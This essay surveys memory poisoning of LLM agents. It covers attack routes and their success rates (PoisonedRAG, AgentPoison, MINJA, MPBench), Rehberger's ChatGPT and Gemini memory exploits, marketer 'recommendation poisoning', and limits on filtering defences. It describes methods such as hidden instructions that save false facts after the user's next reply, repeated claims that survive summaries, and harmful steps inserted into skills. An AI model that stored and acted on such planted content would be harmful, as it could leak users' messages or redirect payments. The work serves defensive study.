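# Must more useful persistent memory make AI agents easier to exploit?

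## How agents keep memories and how those memories are poisoned

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads a request, chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as an email client, a web browser or a payment system. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, and each session starts with a fresh context window, the text that the model can read at once. Developers therefore give many agents persistent memory, which is information that the agent stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones. The agent can then reuse a customer's preferred invoice format, or the fix that worked the last time a build failed, without being told again.

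Persistence also helps attackers. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that misstates a user's preference about where to send outgoing invoices. An agent without memory that follows the email may leak one invoice. An agent with memory may store the false preference and leak every later invoice too, long after the email has left its context. This is memory poisoning, which means causing an agent to store content that serves an attacker when the agent later retrieves it. The question is whether designers can make memory more useful without making it easier to exploit. The tradeoff may depend on the work the agent does.

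### The store, the write function and the retrieval function

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a memory system as a triple, M = (S, W, R). S is the store. The write function, W, takes the agent's current context and produces a change to the store. The retrieval function, R, takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries.

In a running agent the parts form a loop, which Yang and colleagues describe session by session. Before session t, the system uses the user's request x(t) to retrieve context c(t) from the memory left by the previous session, M(t−1). The model reads the request and c(t) and does its work. The system then updates M(t−1) to M(t) using a record of the session, which contains the user's request, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the tools' results. Yang and colleagues leave c(t) out of this record so that the system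 does not copy old memories into each new write.

That record holds the text of a stranger's email beside the user's instructions, and the write function may keep either. When a later session retrieves the email's content, it appears as part of the agent's own background knowledge. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry came from. An attack still succeeds only if the agent writes something to memory, the entry suits the attacker, and a later session then retrieves it and acts on it. But one successful write is enough, whereas an ordinary prompt injection has to be in the model's context every time.

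Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bigger context window improves recall within a session, but the agent does not automatically carry its contents into the next one. A bigger window therefore does a different job from memory and raises a somewhat different problem.

Agents also store different kinds of memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as preferences and company policies. Experience memory holds records of past actions and their results, so that the agent can repeat what worked. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, often called skills, that the agent loads and follows for matching tasks. An attacker can poison factual memory with a false preference, experience memory with a fabricated record of a past success, and procedural memory with an extra step in a skill. Dash and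 colleagues regard procedural memory as the higher-impact target because it directly governs what the agent does. Some agents also revise their skills with use. They count every run without an error as confirmation, so a harmful step that causes no visible failure can become more entrenched each time the skill runs.

### Memory architectures

The simplest design keeps the full history and puts it into the context of each new session. This preserves everything, including any poisoned text, and stops working once the history no longer fits in the context window. The usual next step is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) over past conversations. RAG converts each stored passage and each new query into a vector (an embedding), finds the few passages whose vectors are closest to the query's, and adds them to the model's input. A poisoned passage then has an effect only when a later query resembles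 it.

Consumer assistants often keep an explicit list instead. Microsoft (2026) describes the memory of its 365 Copilot as saved facts that the user can view and delete. Such a list can be short enough for the assistant to load into every conversation, so an attacker doesn't need to make sure that a bad entry is retrieved. The short list also makes the entry easy for the user to find, if the user looks.

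Systems built for long-running agents do more processing. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, then stores them. A-MEM keeps notes on sessions and links related notes. Graphiti builds a graph of entities and the relations between them. Letta stores memories in a hierarchy whose core section supplies context to every session, and Memora links extracted facts to the original episodes. Yang and colleagues compared all five and traced what happens to poison between writing and retrieval. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the poison word for word, but its search returns relations from the graph, and the relations it returned did not include the poison. Memora can follow a link from a harmless-looking fact to the full original episode and retrieve the attacker's wording.

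Summarising can strip out an attacker's instruction, but it can also turn a tentative falsehood into a flat statement of fact. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent sometimes recorded it more confidently than the user had stated it.

### Three kinds of attacker

The most powerful attacker writes to the memory store directly. They may work inside the company, run the service that hosts the memory, or edit a public source that the agent uses as its knowledge base.

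Another attacker is just a user of the agent. They type queries, read the answers, and rely on the agent to save those exchanges in a store that it also uses when answering other users.

The remaining attacker has no access to the agent or its store and is limited to indirect injection, which means putting content in an email, a web page or a document and waiting for the agent to read it. Dash and colleagues specify that this attacker cannot read or change the memory, alter the system prompt, pose as the user or watch the agent's reasoning, and does not know which model is running. Yang and colleagues restrict the attacker further in their experiments, allowing only one piece of text, added once to one tool result.

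Results for one type of attacker are a poor guide to results for another. The chance that an attack succeeds is roughly the chance that the agent writes the poison to memory, times the chance that it retrieves what it wrote, times the chance that it acts on what it retrieved. For an attacker with direct access to the memory, the first chance is 1 by assumption. Their wording also survives intact, which matters a great deal if they have tuned it to match a particular retriever. An attacker who sends an email must get the text past the agent's write function, which may ignore it or paraphrase it into something harmless.

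Even for a single attack, the reported success rate can halve depending on which attempts are counted. Lin and colleagues warn that the success rates in their survey are not directly comparable. One attack they list, InjecMEM, succeeded in 76.6% of the attempts where the agent retrieved the poisoned memory, but in only 35.6% of all attempts.

The three attackers cannot be ranked simply from weakest to strongest. A malicious user can try many times and watch the replies, which the sender of an email usually cannot do, but the malicious user must share a memory store with the victim. Giving each user a separate store would stop that attacker, unless they stole an account. It would not stop the email attack, because the victim's own agent saves the email's text to the victim's memory. It seems safe to infer that a defence that works at retrieval or later, and stops an attacker who can store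 any text, would also stop one who can store only what the agent lets through.

### PoisonedRAG, AgentPoison and MINJA

Early research assumed that the attacker could add text to the material a system reads. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia pages that the system's operator later copies. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the model. The retriever must rank each added text among the passages closest to the question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. With five added texts per question in a collection of about 2.68 million, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from one standard dataset. However, the attacker knew the questions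 in advance, and the system did not change the collection as it ran.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to agents, including a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences and one that handles health records. The paper assumed an attacker who could insert a few records into the store and knew the internals of the embedding model, although the attack also worked on embedding models the attacker had not seen. The attack also required a trigger phrase in the victim's own query. Without the phrase, the agent behaved almost normally, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

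People often cite this work for the success rate above 80% given in its abstract. The results give 81.2% for retrieval and 62.6% for the end-to-end attack, in which the attacker achieves a final goal such as a collision. Chen and colleagues counted a retrieval as successful only when every record the agent retrieved was poisoned. The end-to-end figure also depends on the trigger getting into the query, which may be the hardest part outside a laboratory.

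*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that drops both assumptions and needs only a user account. The attacker asks ordinary-looking questions that lead the agent to produce faulty reasoning and save it as a record of past work. When a victim later asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record as an example and copies its logic. In the medical version, the agent answers a question about one patient from another patient's file.

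The test for each victim and target mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 ordinary ones in random order. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries left a malicious record in memory, and 76.8% of later victim queries produced the attacker's reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records (MIMIC-III) to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

Two conditions favoured the attacker. All users shared one memory store, which Dong and colleagues say is common, though it is not universal. The store was also nearly empty, since the medical agent began with four records and the others with none. Chen and colleagues had used the same medical agent a year earlier and had enlarged its memory to 700 records because almost every attack they tried worked against four. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III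 fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. This is an early sign that a fuller memory can make poisoning less effective, though the rate fell by only a few points on the other two datasets they checked.

Benchmarks did not focus mainly on attackers limited to indirect injection until 2026. Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels, or routes by which such an attacker can get content into the memory store. Security researchers had been using some of these routes against commercial products since 2024.

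### Demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini

Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI in May 2024 that untrusted content could plant false memories in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes attacks through connected apps, uploaded images and web browsing, and notes that the memory feature was on by default. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

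A month later Rehberger sent a complete attack, documented in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When the user of ChatGPT's macOS app asks it to look at a malicious web page, the page plants an instruction in the app's memory. In every new conversation, ChatGPT then follows that instruction and sends the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker's server. The attack sent the data out through a known weakness in how the app loaded images, which OpenAI fixed in September 2024. The fix stopped planted memories from sending data out this way, but Rehberger stressed at the time that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store arbitrary memories.

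Google generally prevented Gemini from calling sensitive tools, apparently including its memory tool, while it was processing untrusted data. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got past this with an uploaded document whose hidden text told Gemini to save false facts after the user's next ordinary reply. Gemini then treated the save as the user's request, and it repeated the false facts in a later test. Google rated the likelihood and impact as low. That rating has some merit, because the user had to open the document and continue the conversation, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the memory. Nassi, Cohen and Yair later demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini-powered assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and permanent memory poisoning was one of their five classes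 of threat.

Researchers ran all of these demonstrations on their own accounts or test set-ups. The demonstrations show that an attack route existed in a shipping product at a certain date, which tests on a laboratory agent can't show. They don't measure how often the attacks succeed, and they provide no evidence that anyone was using the route.

### Abuse in the wild

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that marketers were trying to poison the memories of AI assistants, a practice it named "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Over 60 days, it reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. They typically hid the prompt behind a "Summarize with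 AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with the prompt already filled in. Free software generates these buttons, so the technique takes little skill.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the claim. It said the effect differed between assistants and changed over time. Several behaviours reported earlier in Copilot no longer worked when Microsoft tried them.

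The method also doesn't fit neatly into any of the three attacker types. Like the sender of a malicious email, the company has no access to the assistant, but after the user clicks, its text appears where the user types. Dash and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who can write through the user's channel. A defence that trusts only the user's input would trust this text too.

Criminals have tried an attack closely related to memory poisoning. In May 2026, researchers at the security firm Socket identified more than 34 malicious software packages that stole cryptocurrency wallets and cloud credentials, according to Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026). The packages also planted altered versions of the project files from which AI coding assistants take their instructions. These files persist from one session to the next, but the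 assistant did not write them, so altering them is not memory poisoning. The attack does make an attacker with direct write access seem more realistic, since a developer who installs a malicious package gives a stranger that access.

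## How usefulness and exploitability are measured

Researchers can compare the security of two designs by counting the openings each gives an attacker, or by attacking both and counting how often the attacks succeed. Counting openings takes less work and covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, but only a real attempt shows whether an attacker can exploit a given opening.

### Attack surface

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, counted attack opportunities to judge whether a new version of Windows was more secure than the one before it. Attack opportunities are features of a running system that attackers tend to use, such as open network sockets, services that start by default and guest accounts. The more of these a system exposes, the larger its attack surface. They chose this measure over a bug count because a bug count leaves out undiscovered bugs and treats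 trivial and serious ones alike.

The count weighted 20 kinds of feature. An open socket added 1.0, and a service added 0.4, plus 0.8 if it ran by default and 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server installed scored 598.3, and following Microsoft's security checklist lowered the score to 395.4. The Code Red worm did not affect machines secured this way.

Howard and colleagues warned against reading much into the total score. A system with many open sockets and no weak file permissions could get the same score as one with many weak file permissions and no open sockets. They also thought it would be a big mistake to compare Windows with Linux this way, since they have different features and face different threats.

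Wing later helped develop a more systematic version. The analyst lists the methods (pieces of code) through which data enters or leaves the system, the channels that connect it to the outside, and the stored data that outsiders can reach. Each item's score is its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. For example, a method that runs with administrator rights and accepts requests from anyone scores much higher than one that has few rights and requires a login. The analyst totals the scores for methods, channels and data separately to avoid adding unlike items, such as sockets and files.

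Both versions measure the opportunity for attack. A system with a large attack surface may never be successfully attacked, and one with a single opening may be compromised on the first attempt. Neither version accounts for how useful an opening is. This is a serious gap for memory, because the same opening often lets in both useful facts and an attacker's false preference.

### The four write channels

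For agent memory, the obvious things to count are the four write channels that Dash and colleagues distinguish. They differ in what sets off the write and in what determines the stored content:

- Explicit instruction: something the agent reads tells it to remember a statement, and the agent stores the statement as given.
- Standing policy: the system prompt, which holds the developer's permanent instructions, tells the agent to save anything relevant or important, and the model judges what qualifies.
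- Compaction: the session ends or the context window fills up, and the model summarises what has happened into persistent memory.
- Experience into procedure: the agent completes a task, recovers from an error or finds a new way of working, and writes up what it did as a reusable skill.

An attacker who uses explicit instruction controls the stored wording but has to write something that looks like a command. On the other three channels, the model decides what to keep, so the attacker's text has to seem worth keeping. With compaction, the attacker can also repeat a claim until the model treats it as important, or supply enough text to fill the context window and force a summary while the poisoned text is still in it.

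The memory also depends on these channels to be useful. Removing the standing policy stops some attacks, but it stops the agent from picking up preferences that the user mentions in passing.

Dash and colleagues go on to list nine weaknesses that make the channels exploitable.

| Layer | Weakness | Write channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Cannot reliably tell instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
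| Model | Loses track of which source a statement came from | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompt | Vague rules about what to save | Standing policy |
| Prompt | No rule to separate trusted from untrusted sources in summaries | Compaction |
| Architecture | No check between the decision to write and the write itself | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| Architecture | All sources share one context window | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
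| Architecture | Outsiders can trigger compaction with long text | Compaction |
| Architecture | No check on new skills | Experience into procedure |
| Architecture | Repeated use entrenches a harmful step in a skill | Experience into procedure |

Seven of the nine weaknesses lie outside the model, where an agent's developer can address them without closing a channel. For example, the developer could write a compaction prompt that excludes untrusted sources. Compaction would still run, but the summaries would lack whatever was useful in the user's emails. The two weaknesses in the model are harder to address, and Dash and colleagues regard them as inherent limitations of language models.

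The number of channels is only a rough guide to how easily an agent can be poisoned. Of the two agents tested, HERMES has all four channels and OpenClaw lacks the one that turns experience into procedures. HERMES was easier to poison, but partly because it saves more readily and loads its memory into every session, neither of which the count measures.

### Writing, retrieval and action

The alternative is to attack the system and see what happens at each stage. Yang and colleagues did this with five memory systems, and their results for A-MEM show how the stages are related. They built 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks, each within one domain such as banking or travel. The agent encountered the poisoned content in the first session, then carried on with the remaining tasks.

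After that first session, A-MEM contained some version of the poison in 98.92% of runs. This is write success. The agent retrieved poison in 89.84% of later tasks, which is the retrieval rate. When it retrieved poison, it did what the attacker wanted 23.39% of the time. Multiplying the last two figures gives the later-task reach, the share of all later tasks in which the attacker got their way:

0.8984 × 0.2339 ≈ 0.21

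The reported figure is 21.02%. The calculation leaves out the 98.92% write success rate because the retrieval rate already covers every run, including the few in which the write failed. Multiplying by both rates would count those failures twice.

A-MEM stored and retrieved the original poison almost every time, but the agent then acted on it in about one case out of four. When Yang and colleagues used another model to refine the poison for A-MEM, the retrieval rate rose only to 93.37%. However, the agent now acted on retrieved poison 47.13% of the time, and later-task reach roughly doubled, from 21% to 44.01%. The original result therefore depended on the attacker's effort as well as on the memory.

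The same A-MEM test produced two other figures that could be taken for the attack's success rate. In 45.70% of runs, the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once after the first session. That figure depends on the length of the run, since more tasks give the attack more chances to work. In 25.27% of runs, the attack worked in the session where the agent first read the poison, before memory had played any part.

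Yang and colleagues use attack success rate (ASR) to measure that immediate success, but other researchers use the term differently. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) use it for the success of a whole attack. An email plants an instruction in an email assistant's memory, the user later brings up a sensitive subject such as tax, and the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker. The attempt succeeds only if that email contains all the personal information in the user's message. Retrieval success rate (RSR) also has two meanings.

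| | ASR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Share of attacks after which the poison is in memory | Of the successful writes, the share that influence the agent in a follow-up session |
| Yang and colleagues | Share of attacks that work in the session where the agent first reads the poison | Share of later sessions in which the agent retrieves poison |
| Das and colleagues | Share of attempts in which the attacker obtains the user's data | Not used |

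Different definitions of ASR can give very different results. Yang and colleagues report an ASR of 25.27% in the A-MEM test, but by the definition that Dash and colleagues use, it would be near 98.92%. It might be a little lower, because the 98.92% includes entries that keep only a fragment of the poison's meaning. In MPBench, the benchmark that Dash and colleagues built, multiplying the ASR by the RSR gives the share of all attacks that end up influencing the agent, but the same calculation isn't meaningful in MemoryDojo.

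### Measuring usefulness

Researchers usually test an agent's memory by asking it questions about long conversations. One standard benchmark, LoCoMo, has 10 conversations averaging about 600 turns, with 1,986 questions about them, according to *The Sleeping Agent* (2026). Another, LongMemEval, has 500 questions, each with its own chat history, which *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) puts at roughly 50 sessions. Some of its questions need a single fact, while others require the assistant to combine information from several sessions, notice that a fact has changed or admit that it doesn't have the answer. Recent systems do well on both benchmarks. *EnSIMem* (2026) reports that a single memory design scored about 90% on LoCoMo and 92.8% on LongMemEval.

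LoCoMo includes more than 400 adversarial questions, which an agent gets right by replying that it has no information. An agent whose memory had lost everything would therefore get full marks on them. *The Sleeping Agent* leaves these questions out of its main results for that reason. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) also excludes them, leaving 1,540 questions.

An agent can also have good recall but perform tasks poorly. *MemoryArena* (2026) tests agents on chains of tasks in which later steps depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo scored only 40–60% on these chains. So "more useful" could mean better recall or better task performance, and a finding about one may not apply to the other.

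Counting completed tasks does not show whether the agent needed its memory to complete them. Yang and colleagues assembled their sequences from tasks designed for single sessions, so a high completion rate is little evidence that memory helped. In some runs, they therefore added a LongMemEval question at the end, which the agent had to answer from memory.

A more direct approach is to run the same agent with and without memory and compare the results. *Leto* (2026) does this with two measures. The useful rate is the share of test items that the agent passes with memory but fails without it. The harmful rate is the share that it fails with memory but passes without it, which can happen even when there is no attacker. A memory with a useful rate of 20% and a harmful rate of 5% raises the agent's pass rate by 15 percentage points.

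### Utility retained

An agent with a useless memory can have a low attack success rate, because an agent that never retrieves anything can't retrieve poisoned memories. Das and colleagues attacked an email assistant with no persistent memory, and the attack succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts (5%) with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of 60 with GPT-5-mini. But averaged over seven kinds of ordinary task, the same assistant succeeded only 18% of the time with Gemini and 14% with GPT-5-mini. With a RAG memory and no defences, each model averaged 99% on the same tasks.

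An attack can also miss its target and still ruin the memory. Karunanidhi therefore measures utility retained, which is the share of a memory's normal value that survives while it contains poison. The test used 120 LongMemEval questions and added three false memories for each, about 1.2% of everything stored. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%:

utility retained = 0.300 / 0.850 ≈ 35%

Only part of the loss came from the agent giving the attacker's false answer. Poison can also crowd out the genuine evidence, so the agent gives some other wrong answer or none. A count of successful attacks would exclude those failures.

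Utility retained is a ratio, so it should be reported with the clean score. A poor memory that scores 20% both before and after an attack has retained 100%. The ratio also assumes that a worthless memory would score zero, but in another of Karunanidhi's tests, accuracy was still 4.17% when none of the relevant memories reached the model. Using that as the floor lowers the 35% to about 32%. The correction is small here, but it would be large on any benchmark where agents do well without memory.

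Theft also has almost no effect on utility retained. An assistant that answers every tax question correctly but forwards each one to a criminal has retained all its utility. This is a realistic worry, since Yang and colleagues found that poisoning left their agents' ability to complete tasks largely intact. To judge a defence, one needs to know how often attacks succeed against it, how much utility the memory retains under attack, and how useful the agent is when the defence is on but there is no attack.

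### Comparing designs on both measures

Suppose design A completes 80% of ordinary tasks, and attacks on it succeed 40% of the time. Design B completes 70%, and attacks succeed 10% of the time. Design C completes 65%, and attacks succeed 20% of the time. One design Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. B dominates C because it is both more useful and more secure. Neither A nor B dominates the other, and together they form the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that no alternative dominates.

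B is both safer and more useful than C, but replacing A with B lowers usefulness by ten percentage points. If most of today's agents are like C, their developers can make them safer and more useful at once, even if they would face a tradeoff at the frontier. So one memory system beating another on both measures does not refute the claim that usefulness and exploitability are necessarily linked. The frontier also contains only designs that people have tested. A new design that completed 80% of tasks, with attacks succeeding 10% of the time, would replace both A and B on the frontier.

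Drawing a frontier requires a single number for usefulness, and the choice of average can change the picture. Das and colleagues scored their email assistant on each of the seven kinds of task and reported two averages. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary one. The harmonic mean of n scores is

HM = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

Low scores pull it down sharply, and it is zero if any score is zero.

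One defence that Das and colleagues tested stores only the user's messages, so the assistant can no longer look up its own earlier suggestions. With Gemini and a RAG memory, success at recalling those suggestions fell from 95% to 25%. If success on the other six kinds of task stayed at 100%, the arithmetic mean would be 625/7, or about 89%, and the harmonic mean would be 7/(6/100 + 1/25), or 70%. Das and colleagues report both averages. With GPT-5-mini, the same defence reduced this recall from 100% to 0%. The arithmetic mean was still 84%, but the harmonic mean was 0.

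A harmonic mean of 0 shows that a defence breaks at least one kind of task completely, but not how many. Another defence blocks all writing to memory once the agent has opened the inbox during a session. It breaks two of the seven kinds of task completely, and with Gemini and RAG its arithmetic mean is 71%. Its harmonic mean is 0, as it would be if the defence broke one kind of task or six.

The choice of average can change whether one defence dominates another. With Gemini and RAG, attacks succeeded 5% of the time when the system stored only the user's messages, and 30% of the time when it instead capped each stored entry at 80 characters. Both defences have an arithmetic mean usefulness of 89%, so storing only the user's messages dominates. On the harmonic mean, the cap scores 88% and storing only the user's messages scores 70%, so neither dominates. Das and colleagues argue that the average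 should weight each kind of task by how often the agent's users need it, but no public dataset yet records how people use email agents with memory.

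## The view that the two cannot be separated

On the strictest view, no design can remove the tradeoff, because stored content is useful only if it changes what the agent does later. Memory is most useful when the agent learns from content its user did not write, such as a supplier's email about a new delivery address or the error message from a failed build. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can then change the agent's later behaviour through the same mechanism that makes memory useful.

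Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier make a broader version of this argument in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay about agents that repeatedly observe and act. In their view, the access to web-scale information that makes agents valuable is also their attack surface. They also see no good way to clean up an agent's accumulated state. Summarizing the conversation preserves the injected text, and clearing the state deletes everything useful along with the attack. But they stop short of the strictest view. They blame the architecture of today's agents and write that agents and integrity "aren't fundamentally opposed".

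### True and false entries work the same way

Experiments with no attacker support the claim that one mechanism produces both the benefit and the harm. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store each finished task with its solution and reuse similar ones as examples. One answered questions from health records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on networked devices. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored solution is right, but when it is wrong the agent tends to repeat the mistake, which may then be stored as another example.

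Storing more did not make these agents more useful. The health-records agent scored 16.89% with a fixed memory of 100 examples, 13.04% when it stored everything it did, and 38.86% when it stored only solutions that matched the known correct answer. The driving agent followed the same pattern, scoring 40.53%, 32.48% and 50.94%, while the third agent's score hardly changed. In deployment, an agent doesn't have the correct answers to check against. When a language model judged the solutions instead, the health-records agent still reached 31.35%, but the driving agent fell to 37.03%, below its score with the fixed memory.

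Deleting a bad entry may not end its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that derive general rules from records of past tasks. A faulty rule leads to mistakes in later tasks, and those mistakes enter the records. The agent may then derive the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. Wang and colleagues found associations between old and new rules that fit this account, but the associations don't show that one caused the other.

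They also tested a design that keeps the raw records, derives fresh guidance from them for each task and then discards it. On simulated household tasks with the model Llama-4-Scout, this agent succeeded 54.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for an agent that kept its rules, 33.3% for one that kept both rules and records, and 29.3% for a standard agent without stored experience. The ranking varied with the model and the tasks, but keeping less was often better. Old mistakes can still affect new tasks through the records this design keeps.

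Memory can also make an agent less safe without an attacker. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Remembering More, Risking More* that office assistants and tool-using agents committed more violations with memory than without it, and that the rate rose as memory accumulated. The design choices most associated with the increase were how widely the agent searched its memory and how heavily it summarised.

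All of this makes it plausible that an entry's influence doesn't depend on whether it is true. But the strict view also requires that a defender can't keep false entries out, which needs a separate argument.

### The limit on judging entries by their text

In Karunanidhi's example, a user has 20 Spotify playlists, and an attacker gets the agent to store an exchange in which the assistant says there are 15. The entry contains no instruction and reads like any other record of a conversation. A filter would need the right number to catch the error, and Karunanidhi argues that the agent would then not need the memory. That argument is slightly too strong, since a filter could look up the user's Spotify account and the agent might still keep the memory for convenience. But the filter would then be relying on evidence from outside the text.

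The argument can be made exact. Let H be the probability distribution of honest entries and P the distribution of poisoned ones. The total variation distance between them, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that H and P give to the same set of texts:

d = max over all sets A of |H(A) − P(A)|

If honest and poisoned entries follow identical distributions, d is 0. If no text could ever come from both, d is 1.

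Now take any filter that reads only the text. Let A be the set of texts it accepts. It accepts honest entries at the rate H(A) and poisoned entries at the rate P(A). By the definition of d, these rates differ by at most d, so

P(A) ≥ H(A) − d

A filter that decides partly at random is a mixture of fixed filters, so the same limit applies to it. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this inequality to prove a limit on how well any detector can tell machine-written text from human writing. Their proof holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to honest and poisoned memories.

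If d is 0.10, a filter that keeps 95% of honest entries must also keep at least 85% of poisoned ones. If 100 of 10,000 candidate entries are poisoned, this filter discards 495 honest entries and stops at most 15 poisoned ones. A stricter filter that keeps only 5% of poisoned entries can keep at most 15% of honest ones.

At the extreme of this tradeoff, a filter can stop all poisoned entries by accepting nothing. The 2026 paper *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* describes a run in which this happened by accident. The filter rejected all 23 candidate entries, so the memory stayed empty.

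A smarter model can't beat the limit, because the limit covers every possible way of judging the text. Real filters may fall well short of it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that attackers can disguise some harmful prompts from any filter that runs much faster than the model it protects.

How much the limit matters depends on d, and the value of 0.10 is only an illustration. An attacker who must write an explicit command to remember something produces text that honest sources seldom contain. In MPBench, the best detector caught 67.67% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.00% of harmless inputs, so d was at least 0.67 for those inputs. But the attacker chooses the wording, so a value measured on one set of attacks may not hold for the next.

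The attacker's choice is also limited, because the entry has to serve their purpose. Honest emails rarely change where a company sends its payments, so a filter could reject every such change and lose few honest entries overall. But all of those lost entries would come from honest suppliers who really had changed banks. Among entries about payment details, the same inequality applies, with its own value of d.

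### What the argument takes for granted

The inequality assumes that the text is the only evidence. If the system also records where each entry came from, it can treat a sentence from a stranger's email differently from the same sentence typed by the user. The relevant distance is then between pairs of text and source, which is never smaller than the distance between the texts alone and can be much larger. But it grows only if honest and poisoned entries tend to come from different sources. If the agent is supposed to learn from suppliers' emails, and the attacker also sends emails, labeling entries "email" does little to distinguish them.

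Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, agrees that checking the text is not enough but argues that another kind of defence can work. Louck studies "laundering", in which an attacker's content passes through the agent's own summary or a trusted tool, or picks up fake corroboration, and so looks trustworthy. A machine-checked proof shows that defences based on content are unsound against this. Within Louck's model, a sound defence has to fix each entry's origin when the agent writes it, and a strict enough version of this is sufficient.

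A filter can also get more evidence by judging several entries together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) made this point in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. As the number of independent samples from one source grows, the total variation distance between the two kinds of source approaches 1 exponentially fast. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that a detector often can't get many independent samples. Memory poisoning looks like a bad case for the defender, because the attacker needs only one successful write and may never supply a second sample.

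The strict view also assumes that a stored entry can cause any action. The inequality counts accepted entries but does not measure the damage they do. If text from an email could change how the agent lays out a report but could not make it send money, accepting 85% of poisoned entries would be far less serious. The main way to build such an agent is information-flow control, which labels data by origin and restricts actions by label. It would not stop the agent from giving the wrong number of playlists, and it would prevent honest emails from updating payment details without further checks. But it would limit which actions a stored entry can cause, so the strict view's assumption would no longer hold.

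### MPBench

Dash and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for the strict view. MPBench contains 3,240 attack cases. Each gives the agent an ordinary task, such as reading a file or handling email, and hides the attack in material the agent must process. After the session, a language model judge checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it does, the agent gets a question on a related subject in a new session, and the judge checks whether the answer follows the instruction.

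The cases fall into six classes:

- Explicit command: the text tells the agent to remember something.
- Conditional command: the text tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply such as "yes".
- Repetition: the text makes the same claim several times, so that a summary is likely to include it.
- False fact: the text states a false policy or preference as ordinary information.
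- False precedent: the text describes a past task that never happened, including a step that helps the attacker.
- Skill insertion: the text leads the agent to include a harmful step in a new skill.

The first five classes have 600 cases each, and the last, which applies only to HERMES, has 240. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts and memory settings. The table gives write success ("written"), later influence once written ("influence") and the two multiplied ("product").

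| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: influence | OpenClaw: product | HERMES: written | HERMES: influence | HERMES: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
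| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Skill insertion | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

Write success averaged 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES, and later influence averaged 17.40% on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES. The product of the two rates averaged about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for HERMES over the five classes that both agents faced.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to HERMES saving memories more readily than OpenClaw and loading them into every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves its memories only when it calls a search tool. They argue that permissive writing and automatic loading help an agent with long tasks but also make it easier to poison, and conclude that there is an "inherent tension" between capability and security.

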